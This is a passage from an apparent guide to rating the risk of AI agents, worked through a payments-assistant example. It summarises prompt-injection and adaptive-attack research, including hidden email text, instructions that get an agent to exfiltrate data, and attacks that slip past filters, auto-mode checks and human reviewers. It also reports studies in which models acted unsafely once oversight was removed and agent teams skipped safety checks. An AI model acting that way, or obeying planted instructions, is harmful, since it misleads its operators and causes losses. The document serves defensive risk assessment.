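Dehghantanha proposes a simpler measure, privilege-escalation distance, which is the fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. To find it, the team draws each stage of the system as a point and adds an arrow wherever one stage can influence the next. Each arrow counts as one step.

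Suppose suppliers can email the payments assistant or upload invoices to a web portal, which copies them into the ledger. An attacker then has two routes to a payment:

- supplier's email → assistant → payment (two steps)
- portal upload → ledger → assistant → payment (three steps)

The privilege-escalation distance is two, the length of the shorter route. If the company adds a program that passes on only the invoice number from each email, the email route grows to three steps and the distance rises to three. Closing the mailbox would also raise the distance to three, because the three-step portal route would remain.

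Dehghantanha interprets a greater distance as more barriers to an attack, but the barriers may be weak. A filter that lets almost everything through adds one step, the same as a clerk who checks every payment. The count also depends on how detailed the graph is. Splitting the assistant into a planning part and an acting part would add a step but no protection. The measure is therefore most useful for finding the shortest route and for comparing versions of one agent on the same graph. It also mixes exposure with privilege, so the team should record it beside the privilege rating but not let it change that rating.

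### What an action does and what makes it worse

The same permission can allow very different amounts of damage depending on the circumstances. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) separates harm intensity, the harm in the action itself, from five conditions that can make it worse.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example for the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | What the action directly does | It sends €500 or €5,000 to a thief |
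| Scale | How many people, records or systems the action directly touches | It pays one false account or fifty |
| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless the target is | The unpaid supplier is a large firm or a sole trader |
| System dependency | How much else relies on the target | It misses the stationery bill or the electricity bill |
| Oversight | Whether anyone or anything can stop the action in time | A clerk confirms the payment or nobody does |
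| Reversibility | Whether anyone can restore the earlier state | The bank can recover the money or it can't |

Shang and colleagues define the dimensions so that each fact counts under only one. Sending a leaked password to a thousand people instead of one increases the scale but not the intensity. Having backups affects reversibility, not susceptibility. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a single volume, so the scale was small. The damage was severe because rental companies depended on that volume, and the API required no confirmation and had no way to undo the deletion.

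The researchers also changed one dimension at a time in recorded agent tasks and had models choose the next action. When they removed oversight in cases where a model had originally acted safely, the model acted unsafely in 45 of 86. When they increased the scale in such cases, it acted unsafely in 14 of 78. AI judges decided which actions were unsafe and agreed with human reviewers about 79% of the time in a validation sample. The results suggest that a company can't count on a model to become more careful as the stakes rise. But they describe how models behave, so they don't show how much weight each dimension should have in a risk rating.

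Five of the six dimensions belong in the privilege rating. Oversight does not, because the ratings for autonomy and guardrails already cover it.

### How a payment cap changes the rating

The assistant's list of tools doesn't show how much money it could lose. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains a common reason. OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account, grants permission for a type of operation, such as making payments, but not for particular values, such as amounts. The company therefore has to look outside these permissions for the €5,000 limit and check that software enforces it.

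The assistant takes about a minute per payment, and no software holds it to its usual 40 payments a day. An attacker who controlled it for an eight-hour working day could therefore make it send 480 payments. At €5,000 each, the loss would be €2.4 million, or less if the account ran out of money first. Raising the limit to €50,000 would increase the possible loss to €24 million. Keeping the €5,000 limit and adding a cap of €100,000 a day on payments without approval would stop the loss at €100,000, after 20 payments. These last two versions have the same mailbox, ledger and payment tool, but their blast radius differs by a factor of 240.

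A privilege scale can use this worst case directly. Published scoring schemes have their own scales for permissions and impact. The scale below is an example, and each company would set its own amounts.

| Rating | Worst result of one day's misuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing changes and no confidential data gets out | An agent reads public exchange rates |
| 2 | Staff can reverse all the damage within a day | An agent sorts invoices into folders |
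| 3 | Lasting damage of up to €100,000 | The payments assistant with the daily cap |
| 4 | Lasting damage of up to €5 million | The payments assistant as it is |
| 5 | Greater damage, or the power to grant access to other systems | The payments assistant with a €50,000 limit |

The payments assistant rates 4. The team also has to judge where other kinds of damage belong on the scale. For instance, a leak of the ledger through payment references would be permanent but would probably harm this company less than the false payments.

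Every agent's rating should cover a full working day, even if a clerk checks its work every hour, because faster checks count under monitoring. The €5,000 limit likewise counts here rather than as a guardrail. The team should write the €2.4 million next to the rating of 4, because an agent that could lose only €150,000 would also be rated 4.

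## Rating exposure to malicious input

The payments assistant could lose €2.4 million in a day, but only if an attacker got it to follow their instructions. The exposure rating covers how easily an outsider could get those instructions into the assistant's input. It excludes any harm the assistant causes without an attacker.

### Listing what the agent reads

To rate exposure, the team lists everything that reaches the model, including text that nobody thinks of as input. For each source, it asks who can write to it, what that would cost an attacker, and whether anyone would notice. Typical answers look like this:

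| Source | Who can write to it | Cost to an attacker | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | Anyone who can use the agent | Nothing for a public chatbot, a stolen login for an internal tool | Only if someone reads the conversations |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Low, but the agent has to visit the page | Rarely, because the text can be invisible to people |
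| Emails | Anyone who has the address | Almost nothing | Not if the text is hidden |
| Shared documents | Everyone with editing rights | An account, or a file that a colleague will upload | Perhaps, if colleagues read the document closely |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool | Publishing a tool or breaking into an existing one | Rarely, since few people reread them |
| Tool outputs | Anyone who can put data into the system behind the tool | From filling in a form to a break-in | Rarely |
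| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent might save | One successful injection | Rarely, and the effect may come weeks later |
| Other agents | Anyone who can write to what those agents read | The cheapest route into any of them | Only if someone checks their messages |

Tool descriptions are easy to forget when rating exposure. They describe what each tool does and how to call it, so they are part of the model's input even if no user sees them. Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker may control this kind of text as well as prompts and retrieved documents.

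The answer to "who can write to it" should be based on who originally wrote the text. For example, a supplier may have written the invoice description that a clerk typed into the ledger. Shi and colleagues suggest labelling data with its source as it enters the system, which would keep the supplier's authorship visible after the clerk copies the text.

The team should also note how long planted text would last. In Dehghantanha's survey, an injection through a prompt or a web page typically lasts one session. Text planted in a search index or in the agent's memory lasts until someone removes it.

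### Five kinds of attacker

Dehghantanha distinguishes five classes of attacker. Matching them to the list of sources is a good way to find gaps in it.

| Attacker | Position | Sources to check |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Has no special access and approaches the agent as an ordinary user or through public channels | User messages, links |
| Malicious content provider | Controls material the agent may read, without needing to use the agent | Web pages, emails, shared documents |
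| Supply-chain attacker | Tampers with a component the agent depends on, such as a plugin | Tool descriptions, tool outputs |
| Insider or developer | Can change the agent's instructions, secrets or stored data | Written instructions, shared documents, memory |
| Compromised service | Has taken over an outside service that the agent trusts | Tool outputs, emails from known senders |

Whoever sent the false payment reminder to the payments assistant is a malicious content provider. The company could stop strangers by accepting email only from suppliers' verified addresses, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox.

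Exposure concerns outsiders, so insiders don't count towards it. They still belong on the list, because an insider can weaken the agent's defences or plant instructions where no outsider could.

### Reach and susceptibility

Planted text does harm only if it reaches the agent and the agent obeys it. Whether it reaches the agent depends on the sources in the table. How readily the agent obeys depends mostly on the model and on how good the attack is.

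Many exposure ratings merge reach, which is how easily outsiders can get input to the agent, with susceptibility, which is how readily the model follows planted instructions. For example, a team might lower an agent's exposure rating because its new model is better at ignoring such instructions. But strangers can still email the agent as easily as before, and the next change of model could make it more susceptible again. The team should therefore base the exposure rating on reach alone and record susceptibility next to it. A filter that catches injections before the model acts on them counts as a guardrail.

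Published attack success rates mostly measure susceptibility. For its browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always encounters the attack. A company's chance of having an agent hijacked this year also depends on how many hostile texts reach the agent, so a 1% success rate in such a test doesn't mean the company has a 1% chance.

### Current attack success rates

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has some of the most detailed recent figures. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests.) One test covered 37 scenarios and used 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had collected in public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, a single try succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers'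 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% for 15 tries, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

Attack success rates also varied by setting. With 15 tries, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, where the agent operates a screen as a person would. The rate was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

Anthropic also reports tests with different kinds of attack. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded against models that reasoned before answering and ran without the filters Anthropic adds in its products.

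| Setting | Attacks | Tries per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | Fixed, developed against the older Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% |
| Computer use | Automated attacker, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Coding | Automated attacker, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding | Stronger version of that attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |

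No model is safest in every setting. Sonnet 5 did best in coding and browser use but worst in computer use, so a team needs the results for the setting closest to its deployment.

Fable 5.1's coding figures mostly reflect the behaviour of an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when a safety classifier flags a request. All of the stronger attacker's successes were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

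Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. In October, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, so about 2.9% of attacks succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes some older and smaller models, found an average success rate of 19.6% when an AI judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and 15.4% when automated checks did.

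The definition of success can make an even bigger difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack generally had to cause a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final reply to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. The higher figure would be the one to use for the payments assistant, because a false payment costs the same even if the assistant reports it afterwards.

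Those models are from 2025, so their rates are out of date. Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched the contest in October with $300,000 in prizes. Even the September system card predates Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A team recording a rate should include the model, the setting, the number of tries, the kind of attacker and the date.

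### How repeated tries add up

A low rate per try can still mean a high chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 1% success rate and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the success rate when attempts tend to fail together. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the single-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than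 others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times in one will probably fail again. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern in computer use in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, attacks on it without safeguards in place succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, while the formula predicts almost 100%.

The formula's figure is too low when attackers learn from their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, although the original success rate for Claude models was between 0.5% and 1.3%. An attacker who finds a text that works can therefore reuse it with a much higher chance of success.

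An attacker can also test attacks on another system first. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of reruns. Someone could try hundreds of versions on a privately built copy of an agent, then send the company only the one that worked. The company would see a single email, and setting $n = 1$ in the formula would badly understate the danger.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Practising beforehand is therefore less useful against an unusual agent with private tools. The payments assistant is less protected in this way, because an attacker could easily guess that it reads and pays invoices.

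### Attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark tests an agent against attacks written in advance, while an adaptive attacker sees how the agent responds and changes the attack. A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark shows that the agent resists those particular attacks, but an adaptive attacker could succeed more often.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a program that detects injections, on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed benchmark, but 28.0% of new attacks generated for that agent and defence succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that several defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for harmful requests that users type directly.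 Recent Claude models resisted nearly all requests disguised in fixed ways, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the second study used a small one with 4 billion parameters, so their exact rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models. Anthropic's two coding tests are better evidence. Both used the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan had trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the first attacker to 90.93% with the second, which succeeded at least once in every scenario. A company relying on the earlier figure would have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do.

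The higher figure comes from an attacker that Gray Swan had optimised on the same scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker could seldom do. Anthropic therefore treats the result as a stress test rather than a forecast.

An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested auto mode in Claude Code by running 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a targeted attack by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Rehberger's sample was small, but even a few successes show that the firm's result did not hold for other attacks. His attack didn't tell the model to do anything harmful, so a test that checks only for obviously malicious instructions could miss similar attacks.

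Even a failed adaptive attack may prove little. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, tested its defence with an automated attacker. In most cases the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Developers have a similar problem with their strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find the remaining weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security company, has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but if the claim is right, other benchmarks recorded no successes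 against the model because of the attacks they used.

A team can use fixed benchmarks to compare models and to estimate how well an agent would resist attacks already in circulation. For an agent worth a targeted attack, such as one that can move money, the team also needs results from tests with adaptive attackers.

### Rating the payments assistant

The payments assistant has no memory and doesn't work with other agents, which leaves three main sources of outside text:

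- The mailbox is open to anyone who knows the address. An email costs almost nothing, and white text on a white background would probably go unnoticed.
- The ledger is open only to staff, but it contains names and invoice descriptions that suppliers wrote.
- The payment tool's description and outputs come from the company that makes it, so an attacker would probably have to break in there.

Some rules, such as Meta's Rule of Two, treat exposure as a yes-or-no question of whether an agent processes untrusted input at all. A scale can also show how easily that input can reach the agent. The team should apply the example scale below to the easiest route, because an attacker can choose which route to take.

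| Rating | Who can plant text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the company's own staff | An agent summarises the finance team's notes |
| 2 | Known outsiders, in fixed fields such as dates and amounts | The assistant reads only amounts and invoice numbers from a closed supplier portal |
| 3 | Known outsiders, in free text | The assistant reads emails only from suppliers' verified addresses |
| 4 | Anyone, with some effort or luck | An agent searches the web for new suppliers |
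| 5 | Anyone, at almost no cost and probably unnoticed | The payments assistant as it is |

The payments assistant rates 5. The well-protected payment tool doesn't lower the rating, because an attacker can simply use the mailbox.

To turn this rating into a likelihood, the company has to estimate how many hostile emails arrive and how often they work. If it estimates 50 a year, each with a 2% chance of hijacking the assistant (both figures are invented), it should expect an average of 50 × 0.02 = 1 hijack a year. If the emails are independent, the chance of at least one hijack in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

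If all 50 emails are copies of one text, and the copies either all work or all fail, the chance of at least one hijack drops to 2%. The company would have no hijacks in most years and 50 in about one year out of 50, so the average is still one a year. If the sender instead learns from each failure, later emails have a better than 2% chance of working, which raises both the average and the chance of at least one hijack.

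The 2% is also uncertain. It is higher than the rate for Fable 5.1 on fixed attacks in tool use, but lower than the rate the stronger attacker achieved in coding. With 50 independent emails, a rate of 0.1% gives about a 5% chance of at least one hijack in a year, and a rate of 10% gives more than 99%. The company should therefore record a range and note the kind of attacker assumed at each end.

The company can make a hijack less likely by reducing either reach or susceptibility. If accepting only verified suppliers cut hostile emails to five a year, the chance of a hijack would fall from 64% to about 10%, and the exposure rating would fall to 3. Switching to a model that obeyed 1% of hostile emails instead of 2% would lower the chance to about 39%, but the exposure rating would stay at 5.

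## Rating guardrails and monitoring

Autonomy, privilege and exposure describe how much harm an agent could do and how easily someone could cause it. The other two factors, guardrails and monitoring, describe how much of that harm the company prevents or undoes.

### Before, during and after an action

Most guardrails make harm less likely, while monitoring mostly reduces the loss.

| When it acts | Defence | What it mainly lowers | Where it counts |
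|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Permissions | Likelihood and loss | Privilege |
| Before | Caps on amounts | Loss | Privilege |
| Before | Lists of allowed accounts | Likelihood | Guardrails |
| Before | Filters and automated checks | Likelihood | Guardrails |
| Before | Human approval | Likelihood | Autonomy |
| During | Alarms and stops | Loss | Monitoring |
| After | Reversal and recovery | Loss | Monitoring |

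"During" refers to a series of actions, because a single payment is over in a moment. An alarm set off by the first false payment comes too late to stop it but can prevent later ones.

Stopping an agent requires both ending its task and revoking its credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that ending a task may leave a token working in another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes slowing the agent down, pausing it or cutting it off from sensitive systems before shutting it down for good. It also suggests a restricted mode, in which the payments assistant could keep matching invoices while a clerk investigated its payments. The framework is a proposal and has no test results.

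### Rules outside the model

Some defences, such as a payment tool that refuses to pay accounts that aren't on a supplier's record, work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. Filters and instructions work only some of the time, because a filter has to recognise the attack and an instruction such as "ignore commands in emails" helps only if the model follows it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. The user's text could then no longer act as a command. Nobody has found a way to separate commands from text like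 this inside a language model, so the paper favours enforcing rules on the model's actions from outside.

Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% in one test. An attack written to get around it was no more successful, at 2.6%. The test was small and used a weak model and only one kind of adaptive attack, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

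*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for secrets stored in a model's instructions against an automated attacker that learned from each round of attempts. Every defence that relied on a model failed within 300 rounds, including one that used a second model to screen incoming text. A fixed rule that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers also detected leaks by searching for the exact text, so a reply that disguised a secret could have passed the rule without being counted as a leak. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

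A fixed rule can also miss harm that its authors didn't foresee. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent sees that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within the rules, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. Rules need upkeep too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

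### What an added instruction achieved

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues from the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera measured how an instruction affected a real agent, a research assistant that searches documents and writes reports. The team planted attacks in the search results and scored each attack from 0 (failure) to 1 (full success).

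They then chose a few threats that had often worked, all attempts to put an unrelated link or phrase in the report. They told the model that writes the final version not to include such material. The average risk score for these threats fell by about half.

That result doesn't justify halving the risk of another agent. The researchers tested the instruction on the same threats they wrote it for, and each threat still succeeded at least once. They didn't measure whether the agent became less useful. Its tools could only search, so the test shows little about an agent that can send money. An AI judge assigned many of the scores, and its scores exactly matched people's on 76.8% of 99 sampled outputs.

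### Three grades of evidence

A guardrail rating should therefore come with the evidence for it. Three grades are enough for most purposes:

| Evidence | Example for the payments assistant | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A setting exists | Someone has switched on the email filter | No particular success rate |
| A test passed | The filter stopped 45 of 50 known attacks | A rate for attacks like those |
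| A test passed against attackers who adapt | Testers who knew about the filter kept changing their emails | A rate for a targeted attack of similar skill |

The gap between the last two grades can be very large. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, where the best attack's average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

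Tests that the defenders haven't seen are also more convincing than tests they have prepared for. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it again with both those attacks and others that Apollo hadn't shared. Over the two sets combined, the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

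Even a fixed rule needs a test, because the agent may have another way to pay that the rule doesn't cover. OpenAI advises testing each control where it should take effect, along with plausible ways around it. A test of a defence against honest mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, should use realistic mistakes but doesn't need an adaptive attacker.

AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* has five maturity levels for filtering, from checking only users' messages to retuning the filters on a schedule. The levels help a company find gaps in coverage, but they describe how well it manages its filters, so a company at a high level still has to measure how many attacks get through.

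### What human approval catches

Requiring human approval can look like a strong defence even if the person approves every request. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every request, but most requests are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that they are careless. To test attention more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

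The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment. Even so, a company would need good evidence before assuming that its clerks catch most false payments.

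People also miss attacks when they work closely with an agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request hadn't shown what the command would do to the files.

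In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to have better information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

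Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers compared four ways of presenting a request:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
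| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of showing the consequence is less certain, because the study was too small to rule out that the last two versions work equally well. Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Approving less and intervening more

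Asking for approval more often can make each approval less reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a certain number of requests and then gets tired. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't show how quickly real people do, but the decline among Anthropic's testers makes the assumption plausible.

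Repeated approval is also a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that such approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

The alternative is to ask people for fewer, more important decisions and let them intervene in the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting the agent in the middle of a task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of single permission requests. This suggests people pay more attention to plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

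Intervention is risky for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone steps in. The company should therefore keep approval for the payments most likely to be false. Suppose 100 of the assistant's 10,000 payments a year go to accounts the company has never paid before. Before approving each of these, a clerk could phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records. The clerk could monitor the other payments through the log.

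The team can test the approval step by adding false payments to the clerk's queue. If the clerk approves most of them, the approval step shouldn't lower the autonomy rating, even though software enforces the step.

### Agents that check each other

A company might have a second agent do the checking, since it doesn't get tired. But agents may check less carefully when they work in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same programming tasks. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

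One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients and to fix the problem once they had found it. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to four once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. They call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent keeps to its own part of the work and none looks after the whole.

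Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, let that coder change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and the three behaviours explained them less well. The study covered only Claude models and included no attackers, so it doesn't show how well a second agent would catch a hijacked one. Still, its results suggest that a company shouldn't raise its guardrail rating just because a second agent is there to review payments. The company should make that agent explicitly responsible for stopping false payments, then test how many it stops.

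### How detection delay turns into loss

For monitoring, the central quantity is how much the agent can do before someone stops it:

$$\text{actions before the stop} = \text{actions per hour} \times \text{hours until the stop}$$

If an agent makes 20 payments an hour and nobody notices for three hours, it will have made 60 payments. If it takes another hour to reach someone who can stop it, the total will be 80.

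The team should use the rate that an attacker could reach, which for the payments assistant is 60 payments an hour, not its usual five. At the limit of €5,000 per payment, an attacker could take €300,000 for every hour of delay. A clerk who reads the log each evening could find €2.4 million missing. Checking every hour could limit the loss to about €300,000, if someone stopped the assistant at once.

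These figures assume that the clerk recognises the false payments. Monitoring can also fail because it doesn't cover some risky actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed risky actions far more often than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't monitor file edits.

A monitoring rating should be based on a drill. The team makes a harmless test payment that looks false and times how long someone takes to notice it, stop the assistant and revoke its access. Khan and colleagues recommend setting a maximum time for stopping an agent. Their example for a medical agent is 200 milliseconds with at least 99.9% reliability, which only an automatic stop could achieve.

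### False alarms

When false payments are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time it goes off. Suppose ten of the assistant's 10,000 payments in a year are false. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. An alarm with the same error rates would catch about eight of the ten false payments but flag about 40 of the 9,990 genuine ones. Only about eight of its 48 alerts, or one in six, would be for false payments.

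A clerk can investigate 48 alarms a year, or roughly one a week. If the alarm flagged 5% of genuine payments, the clerk would get about 500 false alarms a year, or two every working day, along with the same eight real ones. The clerk would soon expect every alarm to be false. AWS warns that overly broad filters lead teams to weaken or disable them. The team should record the number of false alarms as well as the share of false payments caught.

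### Why layers don't simply multiply

Companies often combine several defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two defences each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, the combined miss rate is 5%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the rate stays at 10%.

An automated check and human reviewers can miss many of the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 such commands, the check missed 116, and the human testers refused only six of those. Having a person review every command after the check would therefore have reduced the number that got through from 116 to 110. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands but only about 5% of those the check had missed, presumably because some commands were hard for both to identify as dangerous.

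Defences that work in different ways should overlap less. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that several detectors with independent mechanisms are harder to evade than a stronger version of one detector. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks when they tested all the defences together. Without the fixed rule on replies, the remaining layers let through 23 of 5,000 attacks. Those leaks were minor, so the other layers still limited the damage.

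An adaptive attacker increases the overlap by looking for an attack that gets past every layer. The team should therefore test the layers together, or test the second layer only on attacks that got past the first.

### Rating the payments assistant

The scale below applies to both factors. For guardrails, the percentage is the share of harmful actions that guardrails stop before the actions take effect. For monitoring, it is the share of the remaining damage that someone prevents or reverses.

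| Rating | Share stopped or reversed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 50%, or unknown | None |
| 2 | At least 50% | A test or drill |
| 3 | At least 80% | A test or drill |
| 4 | At least 95% | A test against attackers who adapt |
| 5 | At least 99% | A test against attackers who adapt |

A higher number here means a stronger defence, whereas a higher number for autonomy, privilege or exposure means more risk.

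Suppose the company now adds a rule to the payment tool that blocks payments to accounts not on a supplier's record. In a test with a fixed set of planted emails, the rule stops 80% of hijacked payments. The other 20% go to accounts that a clerk had added to the record after receiving a convincing email. The evening check of the log then leads the bank to reverse half of those payments. These figures are invented. Guardrails rate 3 and monitoring rates 2.

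Out of 100 hijacked payments, the rule blocks 80, the company recovers ten and the other ten are lost. This result depends heavily on the share of payments that gets past the rule. If an adaptive attacker got 40% past it instead of 20%, the company would lose 20 payments instead of ten.

The company also has to measure the monitoring figure on payments that got past the rule, because a clerk who believed the email about the new account may well accept the payment when it appears in the log. A drill with obviously strange accounts would make the evening check seem more effective than it is.

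The 80% is an average over many hijacks, and a single hijack could turn out very differently. An attacker would probably send all the money to one account, so the rule would refuse either all of the payments or none of them. The company would lose nothing in four hijacks out of five, but in the fifth all 480 payments could go out, and the loss would be €1.2 million even if half of them were reversed.

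## Combining the ratings into one expression

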